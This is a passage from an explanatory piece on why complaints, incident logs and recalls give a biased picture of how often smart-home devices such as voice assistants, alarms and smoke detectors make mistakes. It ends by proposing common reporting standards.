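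Dividing by the number of devices would solve this only if $s$ were the same for both, which is unlikely. People report a siren at 3 am more readily than a light that flashes in an empty room. Journalists pay more attention to famous brands. A maker that gives owners a clear history of what the device did will probably receive more complaints than one that hides it. The history can also be wrong. Google's log listed the wake word as the cause of Russakovskii's recordings when the cause was a faulty touch panel, so anyone counting causes from that log would have blamed the speech detector.

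Incident records are most likely to miss mistakes that people quickly correct. If a resident enters the code during the abort window, the police don't record the false alarm, and hardly anyone reports a lamp that switches on by mistake. Ahsan and colleagues believe that failed and conflicting routines are very common and under-reported, but they have no count. A low number of recorded incidents may therefore mean that a device is accurate, that its mistakes are easy to undo, or that few people own it.

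Recalls can make careful companies look bad. Nest found the fault in its smoke alarm through testing, before anyone reported an injury, and a maker that never ran the test would have had no recall. The absence of injuries also does not show that the gesture was safe, because few of the alarms can have been near a real fire in the months they were on sale.

A fair ranking would require all makers to use the same definitions and publish how many devices were in use, how many hours they ran and how many mistakes they made, including those that residents cancelled. The figure of one to three false wakes a month for an average Alexa device, which became public through a lawsuit, is fairly close to this kind of data.
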